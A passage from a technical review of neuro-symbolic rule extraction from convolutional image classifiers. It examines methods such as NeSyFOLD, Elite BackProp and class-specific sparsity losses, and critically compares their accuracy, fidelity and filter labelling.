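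Fidelity fell slightly, from 98.2 to 97.0 percent, or by about five training images. The new rules are easier for a doctor to accept but describe the network a little less accurately, so these two aims conflict. The network itself has not changed and may still use the collarbone filters. If a hospital kept using it and showed its doctors the edited rules, they could come to trust it for reasons that don't match how it classifies images.

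Several different rule sets can match this network almost equally well, because an effusion changes much of the picture and many filters respond to it. In *Closing the Neural-Symbolic Cycle* (Ngan, Phelan and colleagues, 2023), a single filter for the upper mediastinum reached 91.8 percent accuracy on the training images, compared with 94.8 percent for the clinician's four filters. High fidelity therefore cannot show that the network depends on the filters in a rule.

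### Checking the clinician's choice against the network

The ablation experiments in *From explanation to intervention* give more direct evidence. When Ngan and colleagues kept only the filters for the clinician's four regions, at most 11 percent of the total, the network was 92.0 percent accurate, compared with 96.2 percent for the full network. With only the filters for the collarbones and the costophrenic angles (the lower outer corners of the lungs), it was 54.8 percent accurate, which is close to guessing. This supports the decision to drop the collarbone and suggests that the network makes little use of the costophrenic angles, although the 2022 study lists their blunting as a frequent sign of effusion.

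Together, the unnamed filters contain nearly all the information the network needs, so a rule set restricted to named filters leaves out evidence available to the network. When Ngan and colleagues kept only the unnamed filters, which have no region and make up 81 percent of the total, accuracy was 93.0 percent, compared with 94.3 percent when they kept only the 19 percent that have a region. Rules built from filters with no region did badly, but those filters came from an extreme group that matched a region in fewer than five images.

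Whether a filter has a name also depends on the method. The 2023 paper required an overlap of 0.7 in at least 70 percent of the images and found regions for 99 of the 512 filters. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Distillation* lowered the requirements to an overlap of 0.5 in 60 percent of the images, and 184 filters qualified in what appears to be the same network. The names can also change. A filter with the code DH has the label "trachea" there, in a tree with the same three filters as in 2022, when its label was the edges of the lungs. With the earlier label, a doctor would look for fluid; with the new one, for a whitened trachea.

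### Putting the edited rules back into a network

Editing the rules doesn't repair the network, so in 2023 Ngan and colleagues trained a new one to reproduce the edited rules' output for each X-ray. It reached 93.8 percent accuracy on the 80 validation images. A version with only four filters in an added final convolutional layer reached 92.5 percent, which is one fewer image classified correctly.

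If the new network is trained only to copy the answers, it could reach them through features other than the approved ones. In the 2024 sequel, Ngan and colleagues therefore also trained the four filters to produce the same feature maps as the clinician's four in the original network. Validation accuracy was 92.5 percent (74 correct answers) with this requirement and 87.5 percent (70 correct) without it. The rules they extracted from the new network differed from the clinician's but still relied on the heart and the upper mediastinum.

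All these images came from CheXpert. A network that does not rely on the collarbone or the greyness of the image should have its greatest advantage on X-rays from other hospitals, where such shortcuts are likely to fail. The 2023 paper leaves testing on other hospitals' X-rays to future work, and the 2024 experiments also used CheXpert.

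## Rules with exceptions and automatic labels: NeSyFOLD

ERIC's rule sets for the road scenes have between 127 and 197 conditions, and a person has to study photographs to name the filters in the rules. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) aims to shorten the rules and automate the naming. Like ERIC, it takes a trained convolutional network and treats each filter in the last convolutional layer as on or off, but it uses a different threshold and a different rule-learning algorithm.

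### A threshold that depends on the spread

NeSyFOLD reduces each feature map to its L2 norm, while ERIC uses the L1 norm. One position with an activation of 16 gives an L2 norm of 16, but 16 positions with an activation of 1 each give only 4. The threshold for filter k is

θₖ = 0.6 · mean + 0.7 · standard deviation

where both are taken over the filter's norms on the training images. The two multipliers are adjustable, but Padalkar and colleagues kept them at 0.6 and 0.7.

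The crowd filter from the ERIC example had norms of 0, 2, 3, 5, 14, 16, 30 and 50, with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 16.2. If these were L2 norms, NeSyFOLD's threshold would be 0.6 × 15 + 0.7 × 16.2 = 20.3. Only the images with norms of 30 and 50 would turn the filter on, whereas with ERIC's threshold of 15, the image with a norm of 16 did too.

The threshold is below the mean when the standard deviation is less than 57 percent of the mean, as it is for a filter with steady activity. For example, a sky filter with norms between 90 and 110 might have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 6, which gives a threshold of 64.2. The filter is then on for every photograph, as it should be if they all show sky. With ERIC's threshold, it was off for about half of them. However, NeSyFOLD can no longer use differences in the amount of sky, because a condition that is true for every photograph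 can't distinguish between them.

The result is a table of ones and zeros with a row for each training image and a column for each filter. For a VGG16 network trained on three kinds of scene with 4,000 images each, the table has 12,000 rows and 512 columns.

### A default rule and its exceptions

FOLD-SE-M learns the rules from this table. It is a version for several classes of the algorithm that Wang and Gupta (2022) introduced in *FOLD-SE*. The algorithm produces default rules, which hold in general but allow exceptions. Wang and Gupta's example is that birds fly unless they are penguins:

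- if X is a bird and X is not abnormal, X flies;
- if X is a penguin, X is abnormal.

To learn these two rules, the algorithm starts with positive examples (Tweety and Woody, two birds that fly) and negative examples (Polly, a penguin, and Kitty, a cat). The condition "bird" covers both positive examples and excludes Kitty, but it wrongly covers Polly. The algorithm then swaps the roles, making Polly the positive example and Tweety and Woody the negative ones, and the condition "penguin" separates them. Further swaps can add exceptions to exceptions, such as a kind of penguin that flies.

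The procedure is the same for images. Here are eight invented ones:

| Images | Class | Cabinet | Bed | Toilet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | bedroom | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 and 8 | bathroom | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To find a default rule for "kitchen", FOLD-SE-M gives every possible condition a score and picks the lowest:

I = tp · fp / (tp + fp)² + tn · fn / (tn + fn)²

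Among the images that satisfy the condition, tp is the number that belong to the class and fp the number that do not. Among the images that fail it, fn is the number that belong to the class and tn the number that do not. "Cabinet is on" holds for all four kitchens and one bedroom, so its score is 4 × 1 / 25 + 0 = 0.16. "Bed is off" holds for the four kitchens and two bathrooms, so its score is 4 × 2 / 36 + 0 = 0.22, and "toilet is off" has the same score. The algorithm chooses "cabinet is on", which has the lowest score of the three.

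This default wrongly covers image 5, a bedroom with built-in cabinets. The algorithm swaps the examples, making image 5 positive and images 1 to 4 negative, and finds that "bed is on" separates them. The finished rule is "if cabinet is on and no exception applies, the class is 'kitchen'", with the exception "bed is on".

Two settings limit the size of the rule set. The first caps the ratio of false positives to true positives that a default may have before exceptions are added. Here the ratio is 0.25, below the limits of 0.5 and 0.8 in the group's experiments. The second sets the minimum number of training examples a rule must cover, which keeps the algorithm from creating rules for a few unusual images.

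Each term of the score is half the Gini index of one group of images. ERIC weights the two groups by size, but FOLD-SE adds the terms without weighting them. Wang and Gupta tried this unweighted score in ordinary decision trees on 19 tables of data and found no benefit. The trees had 636 nodes on average, compared with 615 for a standard measure. In an earlier rule learner with defaults and exceptions, the score greatly reduced the number of rules. Wang and Gupta do not know why it helps there but not in decision trees.

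### An ordered list in place of the last layers

After the kitchen rule, FOLD-SE-M learns rules for the remaining images. In the example, the full list could be:

1. if cabinet is on and bed is not, the class is "kitchen";
2. if bed is on, the class is "bedroom";
3. if toilet is on, the class is "bathroom".

Unlike ERIC's rules, these rules are ordered, and each applies only if all the rules above it have failed. An image of a bathroom with a cabinet turns on both the cabinet and toilet filters, so the first rule classifies it as a kitchen before the third can apply. The third rule therefore means "if toilet is on and both cabinet and bed are off".

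A 2023 workshop paper by Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, also titled *NeSyFOLD*, gives two complete rule sets with labels. One of them separates desert roads, driveways and forest roads with 83 percent accuracy and only 16 conditions. Its last rule is "if road2 is off, the class is 'forest road'", where the 2 distinguishes the filter from others labeled "road". Padalkar and colleagues explain that this rule is for unusual forest roads that no earlier rule has caught.

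As printed, however, the last rule can never apply. The second rule classifies every image with the filter "house5_building2" on as a driveway, and the fifth does the same for every image with both that filter and road2 off. Any image that remains must have road2 on, but the last rule requires road2 to be off. The rule seems meaningful on its own, so a reader would notice the problem only by reading it together with the rules above it.

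The other rule set, for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, has 19 conditions and an accuracy of 80 percent. In Padalkar and colleagues' paraphrase of its first rule, an image is a kitchen if it has cabinets, no bed, and no combination of countertop, toilet and sink. The rule itself is more complicated. One of its three exceptions applies when a bed filter is on and the filter "cabinet2" is off, so an image with both filters on can still be a kitchen. Of the 13 filters in this rule set, eight have the label "cabinet", and the labels don't show how these filters differ.

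A separate program, s(CASP), can print the reasons for a single decision. For one forest road image, it lists three: trees2 was on, there was no evidence of house4, and the exception did not apply because trees3 was on. "No evidence" means only that the filter's norm did not exceed its threshold.

As in ERIC, the rules replace the network's later layers, so they are the last step of the combined model's decision but only approximate the original network. In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) warn that such rules often summarise a network's boundaries between classes rather than how it computes the answer.

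### Labels from annotated photographs

The raw rules contain only filter numbers. To replace these with words, Padalkar and colleagues use ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have marked which object each pixel belongs to. The labelling algorithm treats each filter in the rules separately:

1. Take the ten annotated photographs with the highest norms for the filter.
2. Enlarge the filter's feature map to the size of each photograph and use it as a mask.
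3. For each marked object, divide the number of its pixels inside the mask by the number of all pixels inside the mask.
4. Add up each object's scores over the ten photographs and scale the totals so that they sum to 1.
5. Name the filter after the object with the highest total and any others within a fixed margin of it.

With totals of 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers, a margin of 0.1 gives the label "cabinets1_door1".

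In step 3, NeSyFOLD divides the area shared by the mask and the object by the area of the mask alone. The score is therefore the fraction of the mask that the object fills, regardless of how much of the object lies outside the mask. The paper calls this score "IoU" (intersection over union), but the usual IoU, which Bau and colleagues used for their labels, divides the shared area by the total area that the mask and the object cover together.

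This favours large objects. Imagine a filter that detects mirrors and a mask of 1,000 pixels, which covers most of a mirror and some of the wall around it:

| Object | Pixels inside the mask | Pixels in the whole photograph | NeSyFOLD's score | Usual intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 450 | 20,000 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Mirror | 350 | 400 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

NeSyFOLD would label this filter "wall", while the usual measure would label it "mirror". Such cases are likely because enlarged feature maps are coarse, so the mask for a small object easily spills onto the background, which is often a wall, a floor or the sky.

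The usual measure has the opposite weakness. If a filter detects a pattern on a small part of a wall, its mask may lie entirely on the wall but cover only 5 percent of it. The usual score for "wall" would then be 0.05, and NeSyFOLD's would be 1. NeSyFOLD's formula suits filters that respond to part of a large surface, but "wall" may still be an unhelpful name for what they detect.

Padalkar and Gupta (2023), in *Using Logic Programming and Kernel-Grouping for Improving Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found uninformative labels in rules that separate bathrooms from bedrooms. Two of the conditions for "bathroom" are labelled "wall1" and "wall3", but bedrooms have walls too. Padalkar and Gupta suspect that the filters detect tiles. The annotations mark those pixels only as "wall", so the algorithm can't assign a more specific label.

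### How often the labels fit

Padalkar and colleagues tested the labels on three sets of three scenes, using test images that the rules classified correctly. For each image, they found the rule that had applied and which of its filters were on, masked the image with each of those filters' maps, and checked by eye whether the labelled object was visible. If a label had several words, one visible object was enough for a match.

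They repeated the check with margins of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and the share of matches rose with the margin in all three sets of scenes. Wider margins add words to the labels, and each extra word is another chance of a match, even though the filter hasn't changed. If each word had a 50 percent chance of being visible, independently of the others, a label with one word would match half of the images and a label with three words would match 87.5 percent. A high share of matches is therefore good evidence only when the labels are short. Sparsely trained filters had more matches and fewer words in their labels.

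The check also leaves out images that the rules got wrong, where a misleading label would matter most. And it covers only filters that are on, so it can't show whether "bed is off" means there is no bed.

In the workshop paper, Padalkar and colleagues tested labels in a different way. They trained a network on deserts, highways and lakes, extracted labelled rules from it, and then wrote a new rule by hand: "if sand and water are on, the class is 'beach'". The network had never been trained to recognise beaches, but the rule's condition held for 690 of 1,000 beach photographs. This suggests that the two labels are roughly right. They tested the rule only on beaches, though, so it is unknown how many lakes with sandy shores it would also classify as beaches.

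The labelling procedure has since been applied to vision transformers, a newer kind of image classifier that has no filters. Sawant and Krejčí describe NeSyViT, which adds a layer of units to such a network, trains their outputs to be close to 0 or 1, and learns rules from them with FOLD-SE-M. One of its rules classifies a room as a bathroom if it has no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island.

### The comparison with ERIC

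Padalkar and colleagues tested NeSyFOLD on scenes from Places365 and on a collection of German traffic signs. The results are averages over five runs. NeSyFOLD extracted its rules from the network in the second column.

| Images | Network accuracy | ERIC accuracy | NeSyFOLD accuracy | ERIC conditions | NeSyFOLD conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bathroom, bedroom | 97% | 89% | 92% | 52 | 28 |
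| bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 94% | 81% | 84% | 118 | 49 |
| desert road, forest road, street | 96% | 90% | 92% | 127 | 26 |
| desert road, driveway, highway | 89% | 75% | 79% | 176 | 60 |
| 5 indoor scenes | 85% | 63% | 64% | 171 | 131 |
| 10 indoor scenes | 70% | 36% | 42% | 208 | 131 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73% | 75% | 626 | 418 |
| Average | 90% | 72% | 75% | 211 | 120 |

NeSyFOLD's rule sets are smaller in every row, with 43 percent fewer conditions on average. Part of the reduction comes from the ordered list, because a late rule depends on all the earlier ones without repeating their conditions. The count therefore makes NeSyFOLD's rules look somewhat easier to read than they are. But the difference for desert roads, forest roads and streets (26 conditions against 127) seems too large for the ordering alone to explain.

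The evidence for higher accuracy is weaker because the two methods' rules were extracted from different networks. ERIC's code is proprietary, so Padalkar and colleagues copied its results from Townsend and colleagues' papers. For the road scenes, Townsend and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, while Padalkar and colleagues started from one already trained on ImageNet.

For desert roads, driveways and highways, NeSyFOLD's network was 89 percent accurate and its rules were 10 points less accurate than the network. ERIC's network was 82.7 percent accurate and its rules were 9.2 points less accurate, according to Townsend and colleagues' figures, which differ slightly from those in the table. The higher accuracy of NeSyFOLD's rules on these scenes could therefore come entirely from its better network. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, NeSyFOLD's rules lost slightly less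 accuracy than ERIC's, 4 points compared with 5.4.

The fidelity averages need a similar correction. The reported averages are 78 percent for NeSyFOLD and 70 percent for ERIC, but ERIC's average leaves out the two sets of road scenes, where its fidelity is unknown and NeSyFOLD reached 94 and 83 percent. On the five sets with figures for both systems, NeSyFOLD averages 73 percent and ERIC 70 percent.

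Both systems do badly when there are many classes. On the traffic signs, NeSyFOLD's accuracy is 75 percent, 23 points below the network's. Its 2-point lead over ERIC is smaller than the variation between its runs, which was about 4 points. On the ten indoor scenes, its rules are right 42 percent of the time and agree with the network 46 percent of the time.

Padalkar and colleagues reached the 42 percent accuracy on the ten indoor scenes only after changing the method to learn rules from just the 10 percent of images in each class that the network classified most confidently. The workshop version, which lacked this selection, reached 20 percent, compared with ERIC's 36, and FOLD-SE-M found no usable rules in two of its five runs. Images the network classifies confidently probably give cleaner on-or-off values, but rules learned from them describe typical kitchens and offices better than ambiguous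 ones.

Padalkar and colleagues attribute the decline to binarisation: more classes need more filters, and each filter loses information when its norm becomes a one or a zero. For the ten indoor scenes, they also blame the images, which have few distinct edges, and the network's poor features. The traffic signs have clear edges and a network with 98 percent accuracy, yet the rules lose almost as much (23 points, against 28 for the indoor scenes), which suggests that binarisation is the main cause.

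### Groups of similar filters

A rule set with eight cabinet filters suggests that some filters repeat one another. Padalkar and Gupta therefore built a variant, NeSyFOLD-G, that treats similar filters as a group. For each filter, it takes the ten images with the highest norms and compares the filter's feature map with every other filter's map of the same image. The measure is cosine similarity,

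cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢ · bᵢ / √( Σ aᵢ² · Σ bᵢ² )

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations of the two filters at position i. It is 1 if the filters are active at the same positions in the same proportions, and 0 if they are never active at the same position.

For example, in maps with four positions, a filter with activations of 8, 4, 0 and 0 has a similarity of 1 to a filter with 4, 2, 0 and 0, although the first is twice as strong. A third filter with 4, 0, 4 and 0 has a similarity of 0.63 to the first. NeSyFOLD-G averages the similarity over the ten images and puts every filter that scores above 0.8 into the group. It then averages the norms of the group's filters and uses the usual threshold formula to turn the group on or off.

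FEB-RE's measure counted two rarely active units as similar because both were usually off. Cosine similarity avoids this because it compares filters only on images that strongly activate one of them. It can still group filters that detect different things in the same place, such as a pillow and a headboard. There is one group per filter, so a network with 512 filters has 512 overlapping groups, and this number falls only when FOLD-SE-M picks the most useful ones.

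| Images | Conditions, single filters | Conditions, groups | Accuracy, single filters | Accuracy, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bathroom, bedroom | 28 | 11 | 92% | 93% |
| bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 49 | 31 | 84% | 86% |
| desert road, forest road, street | 26 | 18 | 92% | 92% |
| desert road, driveway, highway | 60 | 53 | 79% | 80% |
| 5 indoor scenes | 131 | 83 | 64% | 65% |
| 10 indoor scenes, all training images | 78 | 184 | 20% | 30% |
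| 43 traffic signs | 418 | 320 | 75% | 76% |
| Handwritten digits | 271 | 216 | 91% | 90% |

Grouping shortened the rules by 12 to 61 percent in seven of the eight cases and hardly changed their accuracy. The ten indoor scenes are the exception, mainly because the average for single filters includes the two runs that produced no rules, while only one run failed with groups.

A condition about a group of filters is harder to interpret than one about a single filter. One group has the label "cabinet4_wall5", and Padalkar and Gupta can't tell whether its filters detect cabinets and walls separately or a region where the two meet.

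### Using the rules to correct a network

Labelled rules can show that a network relies on something it should not. In one rule set for desert roads and streets, an image counts as a desert road if a sky filter is on. This rule works only if the streets in the data show less sky. Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks*, retrain the network to remove such conditions. In their method, NeSyBiCor, a person first lists the unwanted and wanted concepts for each class. For "desert road", sky and buildings are unwanted, and ground and sand are wanted.

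The method turns each concept into a list of numbers. For "sky", it takes the filters with that label that count in favour of "desert road", averages each one's feature maps over its ten most activating images, and then averages the results. During retraining, it adds a penalty to the classification error:

penalty = Σ [ 0.05 · Σ cos(r, b) − 0.001 · Σ cos(r, g) ]

The outer sum runs over all training images and all filters in the last convolutional layer. For each image and filter, r is the filter's feature map, while b ranges over the unwanted concepts and g over the wanted ones. The penalty falls when the maps become less like those of sky filters and, with much less weight, when they become more like those of ground filters. Training lasts 50 passes through the data. After every five passes, the method extracts new rules and updates the concepts, in case the network has started to use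 another kind of sky, such as dense clouds.

For desert roads and streets, the sky condition disappeared, and the only remaining condition in favour of "desert road" was a filter with the label "ground1_road1". The averages over six sets of two or three scenes were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rule accuracy | 89% | 87% |
| Fidelity | 90% | 83% |
| Conditions | 29 | 10 |
| Images classified using an unwanted concept | 45% | 19% |

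For desert roads and streets, the share of images classified using an unwanted concept fell from 46 percent to zero. For bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, it fell only from 66 to 47 percent, and the rules' accuracy dropped from 86 to 78 percent.

The penalty may also not work as Padalkar and colleagues describe. They treat a feature map as representing the pattern a filter detects, but the map only records where the filter was active. This is reasonable in NeSyFOLD-G, which compares maps from the same image, so the same position shows the same thing. NeSyBiCor compares maps from different images. A filter that is active near the top of the picture therefore resembles "sky", whether it detects clouds, treetops or roofs. The method may be training the network to ignore the upper part of the image, which would remove sky from the rules along with anything else there.

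Mistaken labels also affect the retraining. "Wall" is on the list of unwanted concepts for bathrooms. If the filters labelled "wall" actually detect tiles, the penalty discourages the network from using one of the better signs of a bathroom. Padalkar and colleagues warn of a similar danger when someone marks an essential concept as unwanted, such as "bed" for bedrooms.

The drop in fidelity makes it harder to tell what the network has learned. For desert roads and highways, the rules matched the network's predictions on 91 percent of the test images before retraining and 77 percent afterwards. The rules now include sky less often, but the network's later layers may still use sky in ways the rules don't capture. Padalkar and colleagues suggest that a corrected network could do better on photographs from other sources, where the sky may look different, but they tested it only on further images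 from the same collection.

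## Training filters so that rules lose less accuracy

ERIC and NeSyFOLD set their thresholds after training. The fully connected layers can use any value, so training does not keep a filter's norms away from its future threshold. Similar photographs can then have norms on opposite sides of the threshold. NeSyFOLD's rules were on average 15 points less accurate than the networks.

Training the network to represent each class with a few filters, or to keep filter activations away from their thresholds, can reduce this loss. The rules then describe a network whose training was changed to make it easier to approximate with rules.

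### A few elite filters for each class

Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi (2021), in *Elite BackProp*, add a penalty to the classification error. It works in four steps:

1. For each training image, average each filter's feature map to get the filter's activation.
2. Add the activation to a running total for that filter and the image's class.
3. For each class, rank the filters by their totals. The top K are the class's elite.
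4. Penalise every other filter for being active on images of that class.

For an image of class c, the penalty is

R = Σ w(c, k) · A(k)

where A(k) is the activation of filter k. The weight w(c, k) is 0 for elite filters. For any other filter, it is the filter's total divided by the total of the weakest elite filter. Training minimises the classification error plus λ · R, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

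Suppose K is 1 and the totals for "forest road" are 200 for a tree filter, 150 for a traffic-sign filter and 10 for a crowd filter. The tree filter is the elite and has a weight of 0. The sign filter has a weight of 150/200 = 0.75, and the crowd filter has a weight of 10/200 = 0.05. If both have an activation of 2 on the next forest road, the sign filter adds 1.5 to the penalty and the crowd filter adds 0.1. The penalty is therefore largest for filters that only just missed the elite. Kasioumis and colleagues call 1 − w the probability that a filter is active for the class, which is misleading because a filter that has never been active gets a value of 1.

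A filter can belong to the elite of several classes. For example, one tree filter can serve forest roads, highways and streets, because trees grow beside all three. Kasioumis and colleagues show a filter that responded to trees, roads and cyclists before the extra training and only to trees afterwards. Another responded to traffic signs and trees, and later only to signs.

They tested the method on VGG16 networks for three kinds of road scene and six kinds of animal. To extract rules, they counted a filter as on if its activation was more than one standard deviation above its mean and fitted a decision tree to the network's predictions.

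| Images | Training | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Different filters used | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | ordinary | 87.5% | 79.0% | 82.4% | 44 | 56 |
| Roads | Elite BackProp | 89.5% | 84.5% | 89.9% | 12 | 36 |
| Animals | ordinary | 86.5% | 57.2% | 57.7% | 54 | 63 |
| Animals | Elite BackProp | 89.2% | 71.5% | 72.7% | 26 | 32 |

The rules became shorter and more faithful, although on animals they were still almost 18 points less accurate than the network. Other ways to make activations sparse can give similar fidelity. A method that keeps only the strongest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero reached 71.2 percent on animals, but its rules used 48 filters. Elite BackProp's advantage also depends on a small K. Kasioumis and colleagues tried values from 10 to 300 and got the best results with 25. With large values, Elite BackProp did about as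 well as its competitors.

A network could in principle avoid the penalty by shrinking all its activations and enlarging the next layer's weights to compensate. Kasioumis and colleagues recommend limiting those weights, though the limit made no significant difference in preliminary experiments.

Padalkar and colleagues combined the method with NeSyFOLD. They trained their networks for another 50 passes through the data, with 5 elite filters per class, except for the ten indoor scenes and the traffic signs, where they used 20. The average rule set shrank from 120 conditions to 36, and from 63 different filters to 20. Sawant and Krejčí say the reduction is often more than 60 percent, which is true for five of the seven image sets.

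The effect on accuracy is less certain. Average accuracy rose from 75 to 78 percent, mostly because of the traffic signs, where it rose from 75 to 85 percent. But the spread between the five runs on traffic signs also grew from 4 to 13 points, which is larger than the 10-point gain. Without the traffic signs, the average gain is less than 1 point, and on both sets of road scenes the rules became 1 point less accurate. Elite BackProp clearly shortens NeSyFOLD's rules, but it recovers less than half of the lost accuracy.

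### A loss that trains filters to be on or off

Elite BackProp reduces the number of filters that matter, but the remaining ones still give graded values. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, therefore give every filter a target for every class. They call the resulting penalty a sparsity loss and calculate it as follows:

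1. Make a target matrix with a row for each class and a column for each filter. Put a 1 in K places in each row and a 0 everywhere else.
2. Calculate a threshold Tₖ for each filter from its L2 norms, using NeSyFOLD's formula.
3. For each image, subtract the threshold from the filter's norm nₖ and apply the sigmoid function: sₖ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(nₖ − Tₖ))).
4. Look up the filter's target tₖ in the row for the image's class and calculate the binary cross-entropy, −[tₖ · ln sₖ + (1 − tₖ) · ln(1 − sₖ)]. It is close to 0 when sₖ matches the target and grows without limit as sₖ approaches the wrong extreme.
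5. Average the result over all filters and images. The total loss is the classification error plus 5 times this average.

Suppose a network has three filters and K is 1. Filter A belongs to "bathroom", B to "bedroom" and C to "kitchen". For a photograph of a bedroom with built-in cabinets, the calculation might be:

| Filter | Norm | Threshold | Difference | Sigmoid | Target | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
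| A | 8 | 10 | −2 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.127 |
| B | 11 | 10 | 1 | 0.731 | 1 | 0.313 |
| C | 12 | 9 | 3 | 0.953 | 0 | 3.049 |

The average of the last column is 1.163. If the network gives "bedroom" a probability of 0.8, the classification error is −ln 0.8 = 0.223, and the total loss is 0.223 + 5 × 1.163 = 6.04. Filter C contributes most of this loss because it responds strongly to an image that is not a kitchen. Training will reduce its response to this photograph, even though the photograph does contain cabinets. When every norm is on the correct side of its threshold by 4, the sparsity loss is 0.018.

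After training, the method rounds each sigmoid value to 0 or 1 and passes the results to FOLD-SE-M, the rule learner in NeSyFOLD. A value rounds to 1 exactly when the norm exceeds the threshold, so the test for "on" is the same as before. The rules lose less accuracy because fewer images have norms near the threshold.

FEB-RE's penalty also pushes each unit's activation towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The sparsity loss instead pushes it towards 0 or 1 depending on the image's correct class.

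### Which filters should belong to which class?

Padalkar and colleagues compared five training strategies on the seven sets of images from the NeSyFOLD tests. Each started with a VGG16 network already trained on ImageNet and trained it for 100 more passes through the training data. The table gives averages over the seven sets, with Elite BackProp for comparison.

| Filters for each class | Use of the sparsity loss | Rule accuracy | Conditions | Network accuracy | Fidelity |
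|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp | none | 78% | 36 | 90% | 80% |
| most active after 50 passes | last 50 passes | 77% | 30 | 90% | 79% |
| most active at the start | all passes | 86% | 24 | 89% | 87% |
| random | all passes | 87% | 17 | 90% | 87% |
| random | all passes, no classification error | 79% | 14 | 26% | 24% |
| random | all passes, no thresholds | 61% | 12 | 81% | 60% |

Assigning random filters to a class such as "bedroom" worked slightly better than assigning the filters that already respond most to it, and led to shorter rules. Padalkar and colleagues suggest that ordinary training with the classification error does not produce the best candidates for the sparsity loss. Another reason may be that the filters most active on bedrooms are also among the most active on bathrooms, which would give the two classes nearly the same targets. With 5 random filters out of 512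 for each class, two classes rarely share any. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, though, because the most active filters did better than random ones on the sets of five and ten indoor scenes.

The strategy without thresholds failed because norms are never negative, so the sigmoid of a norm is at least 0.5 and no filter can get close to "off". On the ten indoor scenes, this strategy's rules were right only 8 percent of the time.

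The results by set of images for random assignment, with both losses and thresholds, are:

| Images | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy, Elite BackProp | Rule accuracy, sparsity loss | Conditions, Elite BackProp | Conditions, sparsity loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bathroom, bedroom | 97% | 92% | 98% | 12 | 5 |
| bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 94% | 86% | 95% | 16 | 7 |
| desert road, forest road, street | 96% | 91% | 97% | 7 | 7 |
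| desert road, driveway, highway | 88% | 78% | 89% | 23 | 18 |
| 5 indoor scenes | 85% | 67% | 75% | 30 | 8 |
| 10 indoor scenes | 69% | 44% | 61% | 65 | 29 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 85% | 95% | 99 | 43 |
| Average | 90% | 78% | 87% | 36 | 17 |

On average, the rules are 9 points more accurate than with Elite BackProp and 53 percent shorter, and their accuracy is within 3 points of the network's. With two or three classes, the rules are 1 point more accurate than the network, but with five and ten indoor scenes they are 10 and 8 points less accurate, so binarisation still reduces accuracy when there are many similar classes.

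### What a filter for one class tells the reader

If training forces a filter to be on for bathrooms and off for everything else, the rule "if filter 145 is on, the class is 'bathroom'" may mean little more than "if the network classifies the image as a bathroom, the class is 'bathroom'". The rule set would be short and accurate because the network has already classified the image before the rules are applied.

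The sizes of the rule sets support this. The rule sets for 43 traffic signs average 43 conditions, or one per class. Assigning 20 filters to each sign takes 860 assignments, and the layer has only 512 filters, so many signs must share filters. But if the random choices are independent, about four of each sign's 20 filters belong to no other sign, and any one of these is enough to identify it.

The strategy without classification error is even clearer evidence. Its networks are 26 percent accurate on average, which is what guessing would give on these sets, because nothing trained their final layers, but the rules are 79 percent accurate. The target matrix contains the correct class of every training image, so the sparsity loss also trains the filters to classify, although Padalkar and colleagues regard the result as remarkable for filters that were not trained to do so.

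Padalkar and colleagues examined what the filters respond to in the networks for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens. For each class, they took the first filter that had to be on in the first rule, enlarged its feature map and overlaid it on the three images that activated the filter most. The bathroom filters were active on toilets and sinks, the bedroom filters on beds, and the kitchen filters on stoves and cabinets. This was also true of the networks trained without classification error. The filters therefore encode more than the class name, since they become active at objects that a person would also use to recognise the room.

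However, three images per filter can't show whether "toilet" is a good label. The sparsity loss requires the bathroom filter to be on for every photograph of a bathroom, including one that shows only a bathtub, and off for every other class of scene, even if a toilet is visible. The better the training works, the more often the filter will be on when no toilet is visible. Covering the toilet in a photograph and checking whether the filter switches off could distinguish a toilet detector from a bathroom detector, but Padalkar and colleagues do not report such a test.

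A similar problem occurs in concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-chosen concepts and then choose a class from those predictions alone. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes how training such a model for accuracy can put extra information about the image into the concept values. For example, a value for "toilet" might also encode whether the room has tiles, which obscures the model's reasoning even though every concept has a name. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that leakage also happens when concepts can only be on or off, but is weaker. In concept bottleneck models, annotations at least specify what each value should mean, whereas for a filter randomly assigned to a class, training specifies only the class.

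With the sparsity loss, a filter assigned to "forest road" must be off for a street lined with trees, so the rules lose the combinations of shared features that made them informative. Elite BackProp has less of this problem because it lets a tree filter stay active for every class whose elite includes it, and a rule can combine trees with signs or buildings.

### Explaining a network and building another one

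In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) train a network so that its filters are easier to interpret. In some passes through the data, the network has to classify each image using mainly the filters assigned to the image's correct class. It learns which filters to assign to each class along with its weights. Post-hoc interpretation, by contrast, describes the filters of a trained network without changing them, so if a filter responds to a mixture of classes, it can only describe that mixture.

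ERIC and the basic version of NeSyFOLD explain an existing network. Elite BackProp and the sparsity loss train a new one, and their fidelity figures measure how often the rules agree with that new network. Padalkar and colleagues recommend random assignment, or the most active filters from the start, when users need high fidelity to the "original model", by which they mean the network trained with the sparsity loss. That network and one with ordinary training have similar accuracy but could still classify individual images differently, so how often the rules agree with the ordinary network is unknown.

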